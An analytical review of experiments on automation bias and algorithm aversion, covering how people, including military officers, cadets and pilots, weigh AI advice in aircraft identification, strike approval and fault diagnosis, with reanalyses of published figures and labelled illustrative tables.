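If people use an AI's confidence to decide where to look, they should look less carefully when that confidence is high. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised January 2026) reports this pattern in an online experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true or false and had an incentive to be accurate. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and made less effort when that estimate was close to 0% or 100%.

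On average, participants followed the AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI estimate of x. Someone who always picked the answer the AI thought likelier would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so an estimate of 95% would make them right 95% of the time. For confident estimates, V(x) was significantly lower than this, so participants lost accuracy by overruling the AI when they should have followed it.

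The two findings are compatible, because people can put less work into forming their own view and still give that view too much weight. Agarwal and colleagues compared how people with and without the AI's estimate reached their judgements. They found that participants responded to the AI about as much as they should have but were overconfident in their own information. The drop in effort had only a small effect on the quality of that information. At least 7.7% of participants' wrong answers came from combining the evidence badly.

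A display that makes the AI's estimate clearer or more prominent may not correct the mistake if the mistake is in how people rate their own evidence. An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues attributed the mistake to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may vary from task to task.

In the experiment's second stage, the researchers used V(x) to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work between people and the AI, then tested them. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's estimates, though people did about as well on those cases without the estimates. When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's estimates made them significantly more accurate, and a signal with three levels worked about as well as exact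 probabilities. Three levels would also be quicker to read for an operator with a few seconds per track.

Agarwal and colleagues' findings don't justify letting an air-defence system decide its confident cases alone. Their main analysis counts all errors as equally bad, and their method requires calibrated estimates. They point out that designers can recalibrate an AI from past cases with known answers, and can keep up with conditions that change slowly. But air-defence systems rarely see real attacks, and conditions can change overnight when a war starts. If the AI became overconfident, operators would put the least effort into the labels that most needed checking. The fact-checking experiment can't show how much damage this would do. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people have to readjust their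 trust when an AI's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other sources. A confidence display can prompt them to do so only if the confidence it shows falls when performance does.

### The US Navy's displays of evidence

In the 1990s the US Navy tried a display of evidence as part of Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme it started in response to two disasters in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the captain of the USS *Stark* judged an approaching aircraft harmless, and it attacked his ship. In 1988 the captain of the USS *Vincennes* judged an Iranian airliner to be a threat, and his ship shot it down.

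Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why it is hard to judge whether an aircraft is a threat. About twelve kinds of information are relevant, and two or three of them are rarely enough. Officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000, but many fly in between. A low-flying aircraft may slow down to take aim or for some other reason. One that doesn't respond to radio warnings may not have a radio that can receive them.

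In tests with the Navy's existing equipment, officers also made mistakes that a better display might prevent. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that some officers confused one track with another or misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a track throughout the scenario, whatever they learned later.

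The researchers therefore built a prototype that organised the ship's data but left most of the decision to the officers. One part, the "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, what was unknown, and what an officer would have to assume to accept the assessment. To regard an aircraft as a threat, for instance, the officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon. Seeing that assumption written down might prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to look.

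Eight experienced Navy teams, each including a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, tested an earlier version of the prototype in a simulated combat centre. Each team worked through four crowded and ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with the prototype and two with only their usual displays. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks in the early and middle parts of a scenario, but not in the late part, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. Teams using the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and their members needed to ask each other for basic data less often.

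The test is valuable because the participants were real officers working as teams, but it provides little evidence about automation bias. Morrison and colleagues did not have the resources to test the parts of the prototype separately, so it is unclear how much the list of evidence contributed, if anything. Officers looked most often at other parts, which showed a track's movements and the planned responses. They rated the list as helpful when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also thought it would help them avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the researchers did not measure whether it did.

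Morrison and colleagues also do not report any trials in which they deliberately made the prototype's assessment wrong. Quicker defensive action with the prototype could therefore mean that teams recognised threats better, or that they became more willing to treat tracks as threats. A little evidence weighs against the second explanation, since teams with the prototype did not warn more aircraft or illuminate more of them with radar.

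A larger follow-up would not have settled the matter. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe a plan to compare eight six-person teams that had both the prototype and special training with eight that had neither. Five more teams had used the prototype without the training, but mainly to help the researchers refine their procedure.

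### When explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can make people trust an aid more without helping them see when it is wrong. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University used an aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when these weren't warranted.

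So an honest account of an aid's weaknesses can correct algorithm aversion and encourage automation bias at the same time. The effect depends largely on whether people can tell when a weakness applies. If an aid sometimes mistakes shadows for soldiers, someone who can see a shadow in the right place has a reason to doubt that alert. For someone who can't, the explanation mainly makes past mistakes seem excusable. *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* (Oduor, 2006) likewise found that showing people an aid's algorithm, in words or graphics, affected how much they said they trusted it, but higher trust is an improvement only if the aid is reliable enough to justify it.

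Later research on AI found the same problem with explanations of individual answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their accuracy, but explanations did not improve it further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

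An explanation of this kind can look successful when judged by the overall score. In the invented figures below, operators accept or reject an aid's labels on 1,000 tracks, 900 of which the aid labels correctly.

| | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Tracks judged correctly | Wrong labels that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 770 | 50 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 65% | 845 | 65 |
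| Checkable explanation | 85% | 30% | 835 | 30 |

The persuasive explanation produces the highest score because the aid is usually right and people accept more of its labels. But they also accept more than twice as many wrong labels as they do with the checkable explanation. An experimenter who reported only overall accuracy would recommend the persuasive explanation, and a navy might too, even though the extra errors could include airliners mistaken for threats.

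Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) showed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations can also help people reject wrong advice. Participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when a maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. When checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze, people had little reason to check it.

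For threat assessment, an explanation is most likely to expose errors if it cites something that the operator can check quickly and that tends to differ between right and wrong labels. "Hostile because it is off the civil air route" meets both conditions if the map shows the route, since the operator can see at a glance whether the aircraft is following it. "Hostile because it resembles known attack profiles" gives the operator nothing to check. Listing only the supporting evidence is not much better, because an ambiguous aircraft nearly always has some suspicious feature that an aid can cite, whether or not it is a threat. The Navy's display avoided this problem by also listing the contrary evidence and the assumptions.

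Experiments with military participants or tasks have tested only parts of this. One used an aircraft task with high- and low-confidence labels, and an Israeli study included an explanation condition. Even a good explanation is useful only if the operator has time to use it. Similarly, sending a friendly aircraft could settle whether a track is armed, but only if the operator can wait for it to arrive.

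## Experiments with AI advice on targets and strikes

The experiments closest to current military uses of AI seem to contradict each other. In some, people gave up correct identifications because an AI disagreed with them, while in others, soldiers and pilots trusted an AI less than a human source. Much of the disagreement arises because some experimenters counted how often people changed their own answer after getting advice, while others compared people's willingness to act on information from an AI and from a person.

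### Friend or enemy aircraft

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The two differed in the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. Respondents practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged five easier pictures and five harder ones. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In some of the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

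After most first answers, an adviser gave its own identification and respondents could change theirs. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing. Regardless of the description, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so every kind of adviser was right about half the time.

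Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it disagreed with them about half the time. They therefore switched to the adviser's answer in at most about 46% of disagreements, and in fewer if they sometimes changed answers the adviser had agreed with.

Most of the other effects were small. With AI advice, people changed their answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the researchers described the AI as extensively tested. Skill made more difference. People who got every practice picture right changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, while those who got none right changed over 25%. People followed the human analyst more than the AI when both were described as tested, but followed the AI more when both were described as still in testing.

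Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in what people knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and found that the predicted rate at which people changed their answers after AI advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to 25% in the middle, then fell to 16% at the top. They relate this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They suggest that people with no background in AI are slightly averse to it, those with some background trust it too much, and those with the most strike a better balance between the two.

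The rise and fall may be real, but the rate at which people changed their answers can't show who trusted the AI too much, because it includes both good and bad changes. Few respondents were also near the top of the index. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and the highest score was about 0.9. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

An appendix has more direct evidence. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with little AI background were to the right answer. People who were guessing would do as well if they accepted the AI's advice whenever it differed from their own answer. The share rose to nearly 70% among those with the most background, which suggests they were better at recognising good advice, although the number of people must again have been small.

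### How often cadets followed wrong advice

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. According to the paper's summary tables, the cadets changed 14% of their answers after advice and the civilians changed 23%.

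Kahn and colleagues give two pairs of figures for how often participants followed wrong AI advice. One pair is 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians, and the other is 8.3% and 18.2%. Both come from the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. They appear to count the same mistakes but divide them by different totals. The table shows the published counts, along with estimates that assume exactly half of the advice was wrong.

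| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Rounds with wrong advice (estimate) | 796 | 258 |
| Changed to the wrong answer on AI advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of wrong-advice rounds (estimate) | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| Published model of wrong-advice rounds | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The lower pair of rates includes rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The higher pair comes from a statistical model that uses only wrong-advice rounds and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The higher pair is the better measure, but the cadets' rate is based on only about 20 mistakes and has a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%.

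Even the higher pair of figures probably understates how often people gave up a right answer. The researchers counted a mistake only when someone changed their answer, so people who were already wrong could not be counted as misled. The cadets identified 77% of the practice pictures correctly and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. If they were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong AI advice made cadets abandon about 10% of their right answers and civilians about 35%. These estimates are rough because the practice pictures had no time limit and nothing in them was hidden.

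### A doubtful measure of aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that people rejected correct advice much more often than they followed incorrect advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

These percentages also use all the rounds as the denominator. The counts behind them, 229 for cadets and 718 for civilians, would mean that both groups rejected correct advice about 90% of the time they received it. That is hard to believe, since they accepted a fair amount of wrong advice. The researchers probably defined following advice as changing one's answer to match it. If so, a cadet who answered "enemy", was correctly told "enemy" and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice.

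The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If 77% of the cadets' first answers were right, they already agreed with the AI in about 200 of their 229 apparent rejections. The remaining 30 or so were real refusals, about half of the roughly 60 corrections the AI offered them. The same calculation for civilians gives about 380 corrections, of which they refused about 80%.

If this estimate is roughly right, the cadets were better than the civilians at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. It is too rough to establish that, but the published figures can't support the claim that aversion was equally common in the two groups, or the claim that it was more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they say that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

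Neither group responded very differently to the AI and the human analyst. Civilians changed their answers 12.1% of the time with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, while cadets changed theirs 6.5% of the time with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. Neither difference was statistically significant. (Kahn and colleagues do not explain why these averages are about half the rates in the summary tables.) The civilians' mistakes therefore seem to come more from a general readiness to take advice than from a special deference to machines. Some may not have come from the advice. Respondents who received no advice couldn't change their answers, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would have changed their minds anyway.

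### Why the cadets did better

The researchers can't separate the effect of West Point's training, the obvious explanation, from the other differences between cadets and young civilians, because they did not assign anyone to receive it. That training includes military decision-making and the use of AI. West Point also selects its students. The cadets were 72% male, while the civilians were 43% male and came from nine countries. Cadets received a small amount of course credit for taking part, and their practice scores suggest that they understood the task better or took it more seriously.

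The civilians had also done the task in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much, because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is reasonable, but they were studying how people respond to AI advice, and that could have changed as AI chatbots became common. They accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI came from those three years. A group of civilians tested in 2025 would have been a much better comparison.

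Their own model also gives little support to the idea that the cadets made fewer mistakes because they knew about AI. Being a cadet predicted fewer mistakes, but a higher score for AI background did not. Some other part of cadet life, or the kind of person who becomes a cadet, may explain the difference.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to the descriptions as a further sign of good judgement. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Paying attention to test results is a good habit, but in this experiment the description was worthless and made cadets more willing to follow an adviser that was right half the time. Someone who oversold a real system to its operators could exploit the same habit.

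### When the evidence is only a memory

People deferred much more in a drone game that left them with little evidence of their own. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes the game, the first version of which had 135 undergraduate players. On each of 12 trials, the student saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol showing whether enemies or civilians occupied the place. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say, with no deadline, which symbol it had carried.

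A humanlike robot then agreed or disagreed, and students could change their identification before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make the stakes feel real, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They had also told students that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire also carried a risk. The robot had warned students that it could make mistakes, but it actually analysed nothing and disagreed on half the trials regardless of the student's answer.

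Students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed but only 1.2% of the time when it agreed, so second thoughts alone can't explain the reversals. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. It disagreed on only half the trials, so accuracy over the whole game would have fallen by about nine points.

If students' first answers were equally accurate on all trials, the published averages imply that they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. They therefore had only a weak sense of when they were wrong. The 53% figure is the one to compare with the estimates of 10% for cadets and 35% for young civilians in the aircraft task.

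In the second experiment, with 423 American adults online, participants deferred even more often. They reversed their identification in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy on those trials fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. These averages imply that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite, so the figures may not all describe the same trials. A humanlike appearance made little difference. People reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid robot and in 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box. In the first experiment, it had made no difference whether the robot was in the room or projected on a screen.

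Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, since the advice was random. But participants had no feedback and almost no other way to discover that it was random. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with a typical student on about eight of the 12 trials, and this one agreed on six, a difference few people would notice. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and in both experiments they deferred to it mainly when they were unsure. In the first, students who reversed had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not reverse. It is reasonable to defer to an apparently better source when one can barely remember the evidence, so the experiments are stronger evidence that people accept advice when they are unsure than that they ignore evidence against that advice.

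More worryingly, most students who switched to the AI's identification then acted on it, though they were no more confident afterwards, at 48 out of 100. In 61.9% of disagreements, the student's final choice between firing and withdrawing went against their own first identification. An officer who received such a decision from a subordinate would see that the person and the AI agreed, but not that the person had first thought the opposite and was still unsure.

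The robot had more success arguing against a strike than for one, because participants were less willing to abandon a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people in real situations may be harder to persuade to do harm. They also stress that the memory game does not resemble real targeting and that researchers should repeat it with trained personnel. The experiment did not test a human adviser, and a confident one might have been just as persuasive.

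### Strikes based on AI or human intelligence

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which researchers asked 2,015 Israeli military personnel to approve strikes, using a detailed replica of an AI system that Israel's military uses for targeting. According to the abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier reproduces (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), the participants showed strong algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

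Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that he, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found participants more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, which a reader commenting on Schneier's post describes as three pieces of source data for each strike. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming that soldiers will approve whatever an AI recommends.

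This evidence is important because the participants were military personnel and the system imitated a real one. But neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions any recommendation that the researchers knew to be wrong. Unless some of the advice is known to be wrong, an approval rate can't show whether people trust its source too much.

Suppose two groups of officers each consider 100 proposed strikes, 20 of which are aimed at the wrong people. Officers who believe the information came from human analysts approve 70 strikes, including 12 of the wrong ones, while officers who believe it came from an AI approve 60, including 16 of the wrong ones. The second group's lower approval rate suggests aversion to the AI, but that group also accepted more mistakes from the AI than the first group accepted from the analysts. The real participants may not have behaved this way, but approval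 rates alone can't rule it out.

The effect of more detail is ambiguous in the same way. The detail may have helped participants recognise sound recommendations, as the abstract's phrase "more thoughtful evaluations" suggests. It could also have made every recommendation more persuasive, including bad ones, as explanations did in some of the experiments above.

The finding also seems hard to reconcile with reports that Israeli analysts approved Lavender's targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later investigation by the *Washington Post*, think those reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Even if the reports were right, the finding could still hold, because a soldier who hesitates over one strike in an experiment may approve targets quickly when given a long list by an organisation that expects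 speed.

### Pilots choosing between a person and a drone

French military aircrew also preferred a human source to an AI when they had to choose between them. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, tested 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators, all men. In each of 64 trials, the participant imagined flying an attack close to friendly troops and received two conflicting satellite images of the target. One came from a controller, a soldier on the ground who guides aircraft to targets, and the other from an autonomous AI drone. Each source had a stated reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the participant had five seconds to choose an image.

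| More reliable source | Students who chose the controller | Operational aircrew who chose the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 76% | 89% |
| Neither | 60% | 71% |
| AI drone | 37% | 28% |

Stated reliability mattered most, as both groups usually chose the source with the higher figure. When the figures were equal, the operational aircrew clearly preferred the controller. The students leaned the same way, but their result could have been due to chance (p = 0.07), as could the difference between the groups (p = 0.08). Marchand and colleagues had expected the older, more experienced group to prefer the AI. They conclude that automation bias was absent and suggest that the preference for the controller was a bias towards humans.

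Preferring one of two equally reliable sources does not make a decision less reliable, so it is a bias only in a weak sense. The choices that went against the reliability figures are more informative. Students chose a less reliable controller 37% of the time but a less reliable drone only 24% of the time, and for the aircrew the figures were 28% and 11%. Even then, preferring the controller may have been sensible, because operational aircrew knew from experience what a controller on the ground can contribute, while the drone was imaginary.

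The experiment can't show whether pilots would follow a drone's wrong advice. Both images fitted the target's description, and the researchers had balanced them to be equally plausible, so there was no right answer and participants had to decide whom to believe without being able to check.

### Why overtrust and aversion both appear

The experiments differ in nearly every respect that could affect how people use advice.

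| | Difficulty | Evidence for checking the advice | Deadline | Imagined stakes | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identification | Moderate, or impossible to be sure | Visible features, some hidden | 10 or 7 seconds | Mistaking friend for enemy | Changed answers |
| Drone game with robot | Hard | Memory of a brief image | None | Killing civilians or sparing enemies | Changed answers and missile launches |
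| Israeli strike approvals | No score reported | Details of the case, sometimes more of them | None mentioned | Civilian deaths, from low to high | Approved strikes |
| French target images | No right answer | Stated reliability only | 5 seconds | A strike near friendly troops | Choice of source |

The last column explains much of the difference in results. The first two experiments tested how people weighed advice against their own judgement, while the other two compared trust in an AI with trust in a person. The same people can score high on the first measure and low on the second. Suppose officers misidentify 15% of a set of aircraft without advice, 40% when an AI gives wrong advice about them, and 50% when a human analyst gives the same wrong advice. The AI's advice raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, which is automation bias. But officers also resisted the AI's advice more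 than the analyst's, which many researchers would call algorithm aversion.

*Algorithm appreciation* reports a similar result from six experiments in which people made numerical estimates and forecasts. They followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, but they gave advice in general less weight than it deserved. People's preference for one adviser over another is therefore a poor guide to whether they trust either enough.

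When people do weigh advice against their own judgement, how much evidence they have seems to matter most. Students who had only a fading memory to rely on abandoned far more correct answers than cadets who had learned to recognise a tail shape. Within the experiments, people with worse practice scores or less confidence in their first answer also switched to the advised answer more often.

Higher stakes are a popular explanation for aversion, and the Israeli study is the best evidence for it because the researchers varied the collateral damage within the same task. Older experiments are less consistent. Marchand and colleagues describe one from 2012 in which 40 people from an air base chose automated advice over human advice more often as the risk increased. In another, from 2016, 126 students showed no significant preference. People also deferred to Holbrook and colleagues' robot although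 the imagined stakes were high.

The stakes may matter less than which option looks safe. Someone who doubts an AI's intelligence about a planned strike can usually decline and wait for more. As the stakes rise, the likely harm from waiting grows more slowly than the harm from killing civilians by mistake. Participants with the robot could not escape responsibility by holding fire, and in the aircraft task "friend" and "enemy" were equally easy to choose. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment here varied the harm from waiting while keeping the rest of the task the same.

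Differences in deadlines can't explain why the results disagree, because participants deferred most in a game with no deadline and preferred the human source under the shortest one. None of these experiments compared a short deadline with a long one on otherwise identical cases. Horowitz and Kahn used limits of 7 and 10 seconds but also varied how much of the aircraft was hidden.

People may also ignore an AI without distrusting it. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulated decisions about lethal force in which participants did not always seem to take the AI's information into account. An experiment that measures only acceptance cannot distinguish people who never considered the advice from those who considered and rejected it. The two groups need different remedies, because better evidence of the AI's accuracy might persuade people who rejected the advice but would not help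 those who never considered it.

The strike experiments are harder to apply to air defence because the cautious choice in them was usually to withhold a strike, which makes caution about AI look reassuring. But if a ship's crew discounts a correct "hostile" label on an incoming missile because the label came from an AI, the missile may hit the ship while they wait for a human source to confirm it.

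## Training, experience and second operators

Armed forces could teach operators to doubt the aid so that they accept fewer wrong labels, but the operators would then reject more correct labels too. Suppose an aid labels 1,000 tracks, 900 of them correctly, and operators without this training accept 95% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct labels rejected | Wrong labels accepted |
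|---|---|---|
| No training | 45 | 30 |
| Training that increases doubt | 135 | 13 |
| Training that improves checking | 45 | 13 |

Both kinds of training more than halve the number of wrong labels operators accept. The first does so only by making operators less willing to accept any label, so they also reject 90 more correct ones. Their d′, which measures how well they tell correct labels from wrong ones, stays at about 2.2. The second kind raises it to about 2.8. An experimenter who counts only the trials with wrong labels would rate the two kinds of training equally.

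### Warnings and first-hand failures

The simplest remedy is to tell operators that the aid can fail. In the 2012 life-support experiment described earlier, the researchers told students to check the aid's diagnoses, yet 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed a wrong one. The experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have reduced these errors, but it did not prevent them.

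In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether first-hand experience of failures works better than a warning alone. They trained 24 engineering students on a version of the same life-support task and later excluded one who didn't follow instructions. The aid announced each fault and gave a diagnosis. They told all the students that it could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students, but for the other half it failed to announce two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

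The students then worked for 100 minutes and dealt with 14 faults. The aid failed to announce the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

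The training greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault. By the second time, the other group had almost caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first miss. The trained students had learned it without a real failure, which could matter a great deal to an air-defence crew if the first aircraft its aid fails to announce is an attacker. However, the percentages come from only about ten students in each group.

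The training did not reduce commission errors. The two groups' similar error rates on the last fault are a weak test of the training, because by then both groups had experienced unannounced faults during the test. The first nine faults are a better test, and on those both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis. Students who had learned to watch for missed faults were therefore no more careful about wrong diagnoses.

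Conversely, seeing an aid make mistakes during training seems to make people check it more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues describe earlier work in which Manzey, Bahner and Hüper exposed students to wrong diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they didn't look at the system more often while the aid was silent. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's 2008 article also found more thorough checking after this kind of training, though the training might not remove the risk completely.

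Missed faults reduced reliance, and wrong diagnoses reduced compliance. Bahner and colleagues consider this separation desirable because operators can keep trusting the functions that work, but they conclude that training must include failures of every function. An exercise in which an aid wrongly labels airliners "hostile" might do little to prepare a crew for an aircraft that the aid never reports. The separation may not hold for every system, since Jackson found that distrust of one drone spread to another.

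### How long the effect lasts

In their second experiment, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested what happens when an aid works well for some time before or after a failure. The 88 engineering students used the most automated version of the life-support aid. For half of them, the first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
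|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single earlier failure significantly reduced commission errors, but nearly all of the difference came from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by only one person. These numbers are too small to establish whether the protection lasted.

Checking gives better evidence that an early failure has a lasting effect. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the difference lasted the full two hours. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking as it rose. Operators who say in a survey that they trust an aid again may therefore still be checking it.

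The researchers had expected bias to grow while the system worked correctly, as trust rose and skipped checks did no harm. Trust did rise over the first three half-hour blocks in the group with no early failure. But students with no earlier failure were less likely, though not significantly, to follow a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct diagnoses (14%) than after five (27%). Practice at the task may have offset any growing carelessness.

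Neither experiment followed students beyond the session in which they saw the failures. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch point out that in real workplaces these effects develop over months and years. No experiment here shows whether an operator who saw a simulated failure in training would still check the aid carefully after working with it for a year without another failure.

### Better checking or more doubt

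The reports of these two experiments don't include how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so it isn't fully clear whether students became better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones or just doubted the aid more. Some results suggest they became better at telling them apart. Students who had seen a wrong diagnosis checked more of the necessary readings without taking significantly longer, and a student who doubted the aid could use those readings to find out whether it was right.

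The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study, who were looking for a camouflaged soldier, had no such check. They distrusted even a reliable aid after seeing it make mistakes. Seeing failures may improve decisions when operators can check the aid against clear evidence, but cause algorithm aversion when they can't. An air-defence crew would then benefit more from practising with wrong labels that a transponder code or a civil air route contradicts, because wrong labels on ambiguous tracks would mainly teach the crew that the aid is sometimes wrong.

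The aid also has to fail much more often in training than in service, or trainees would rarely see a failure. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the aid missed a fifth of the training faults. Operators who assumed a real aid failed as often could waste time on checks or reject good advice. Instructors could reduce this risk by telling trainees the aid's real failure rate, but the experiments did not test whether that would preserve the benefit of the training.

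Some students followed a wrong diagnosis even after opening all the readings they needed to check it. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation after each student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Of the eleven students who had followed the diagnosis, five had opened all the necessary readings. Four of those five could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the display showed a much lower figure. The fifth student knew about the contradiction but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway.

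By contrast, only four of the 77 students who caught the mistake had such memory gaps. The questions came after the decision, so some students may have noticed a reading and then misremembered it. But the researchers' explanation, that people can look at contradicting evidence without taking it in, is more plausible after this experiment than after the first. So a log of which readings an operator opened can't prove that the operator considered them. Having operators say what a reading shows before they accept a label might be better, though that would take time and these experiments did not test it.

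### Professional experience

Airline pilots made a similar mistake in the 1998 simulation by Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick, described earlier, in which they received a false fire message. No other instrument indicated a fire, but many of the pilots later remembered seeing other signs of one, which the researchers called "phantom memory". A debriefing after a wrongful engagement could therefore record confirming evidence that was never on the screen.

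The more experienced pilots in that study were more prone to omission errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow the AI. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts.

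Experience could reduce or increase automation bias. An experienced operator knows more about the task and should recognise contradicting evidence faster, but has also seen the aid work correctly many times and learned that most checks find nothing. The overall effect depends on which influence is stronger, and comparing senior and junior staff who use the same aid measures only the two combined.

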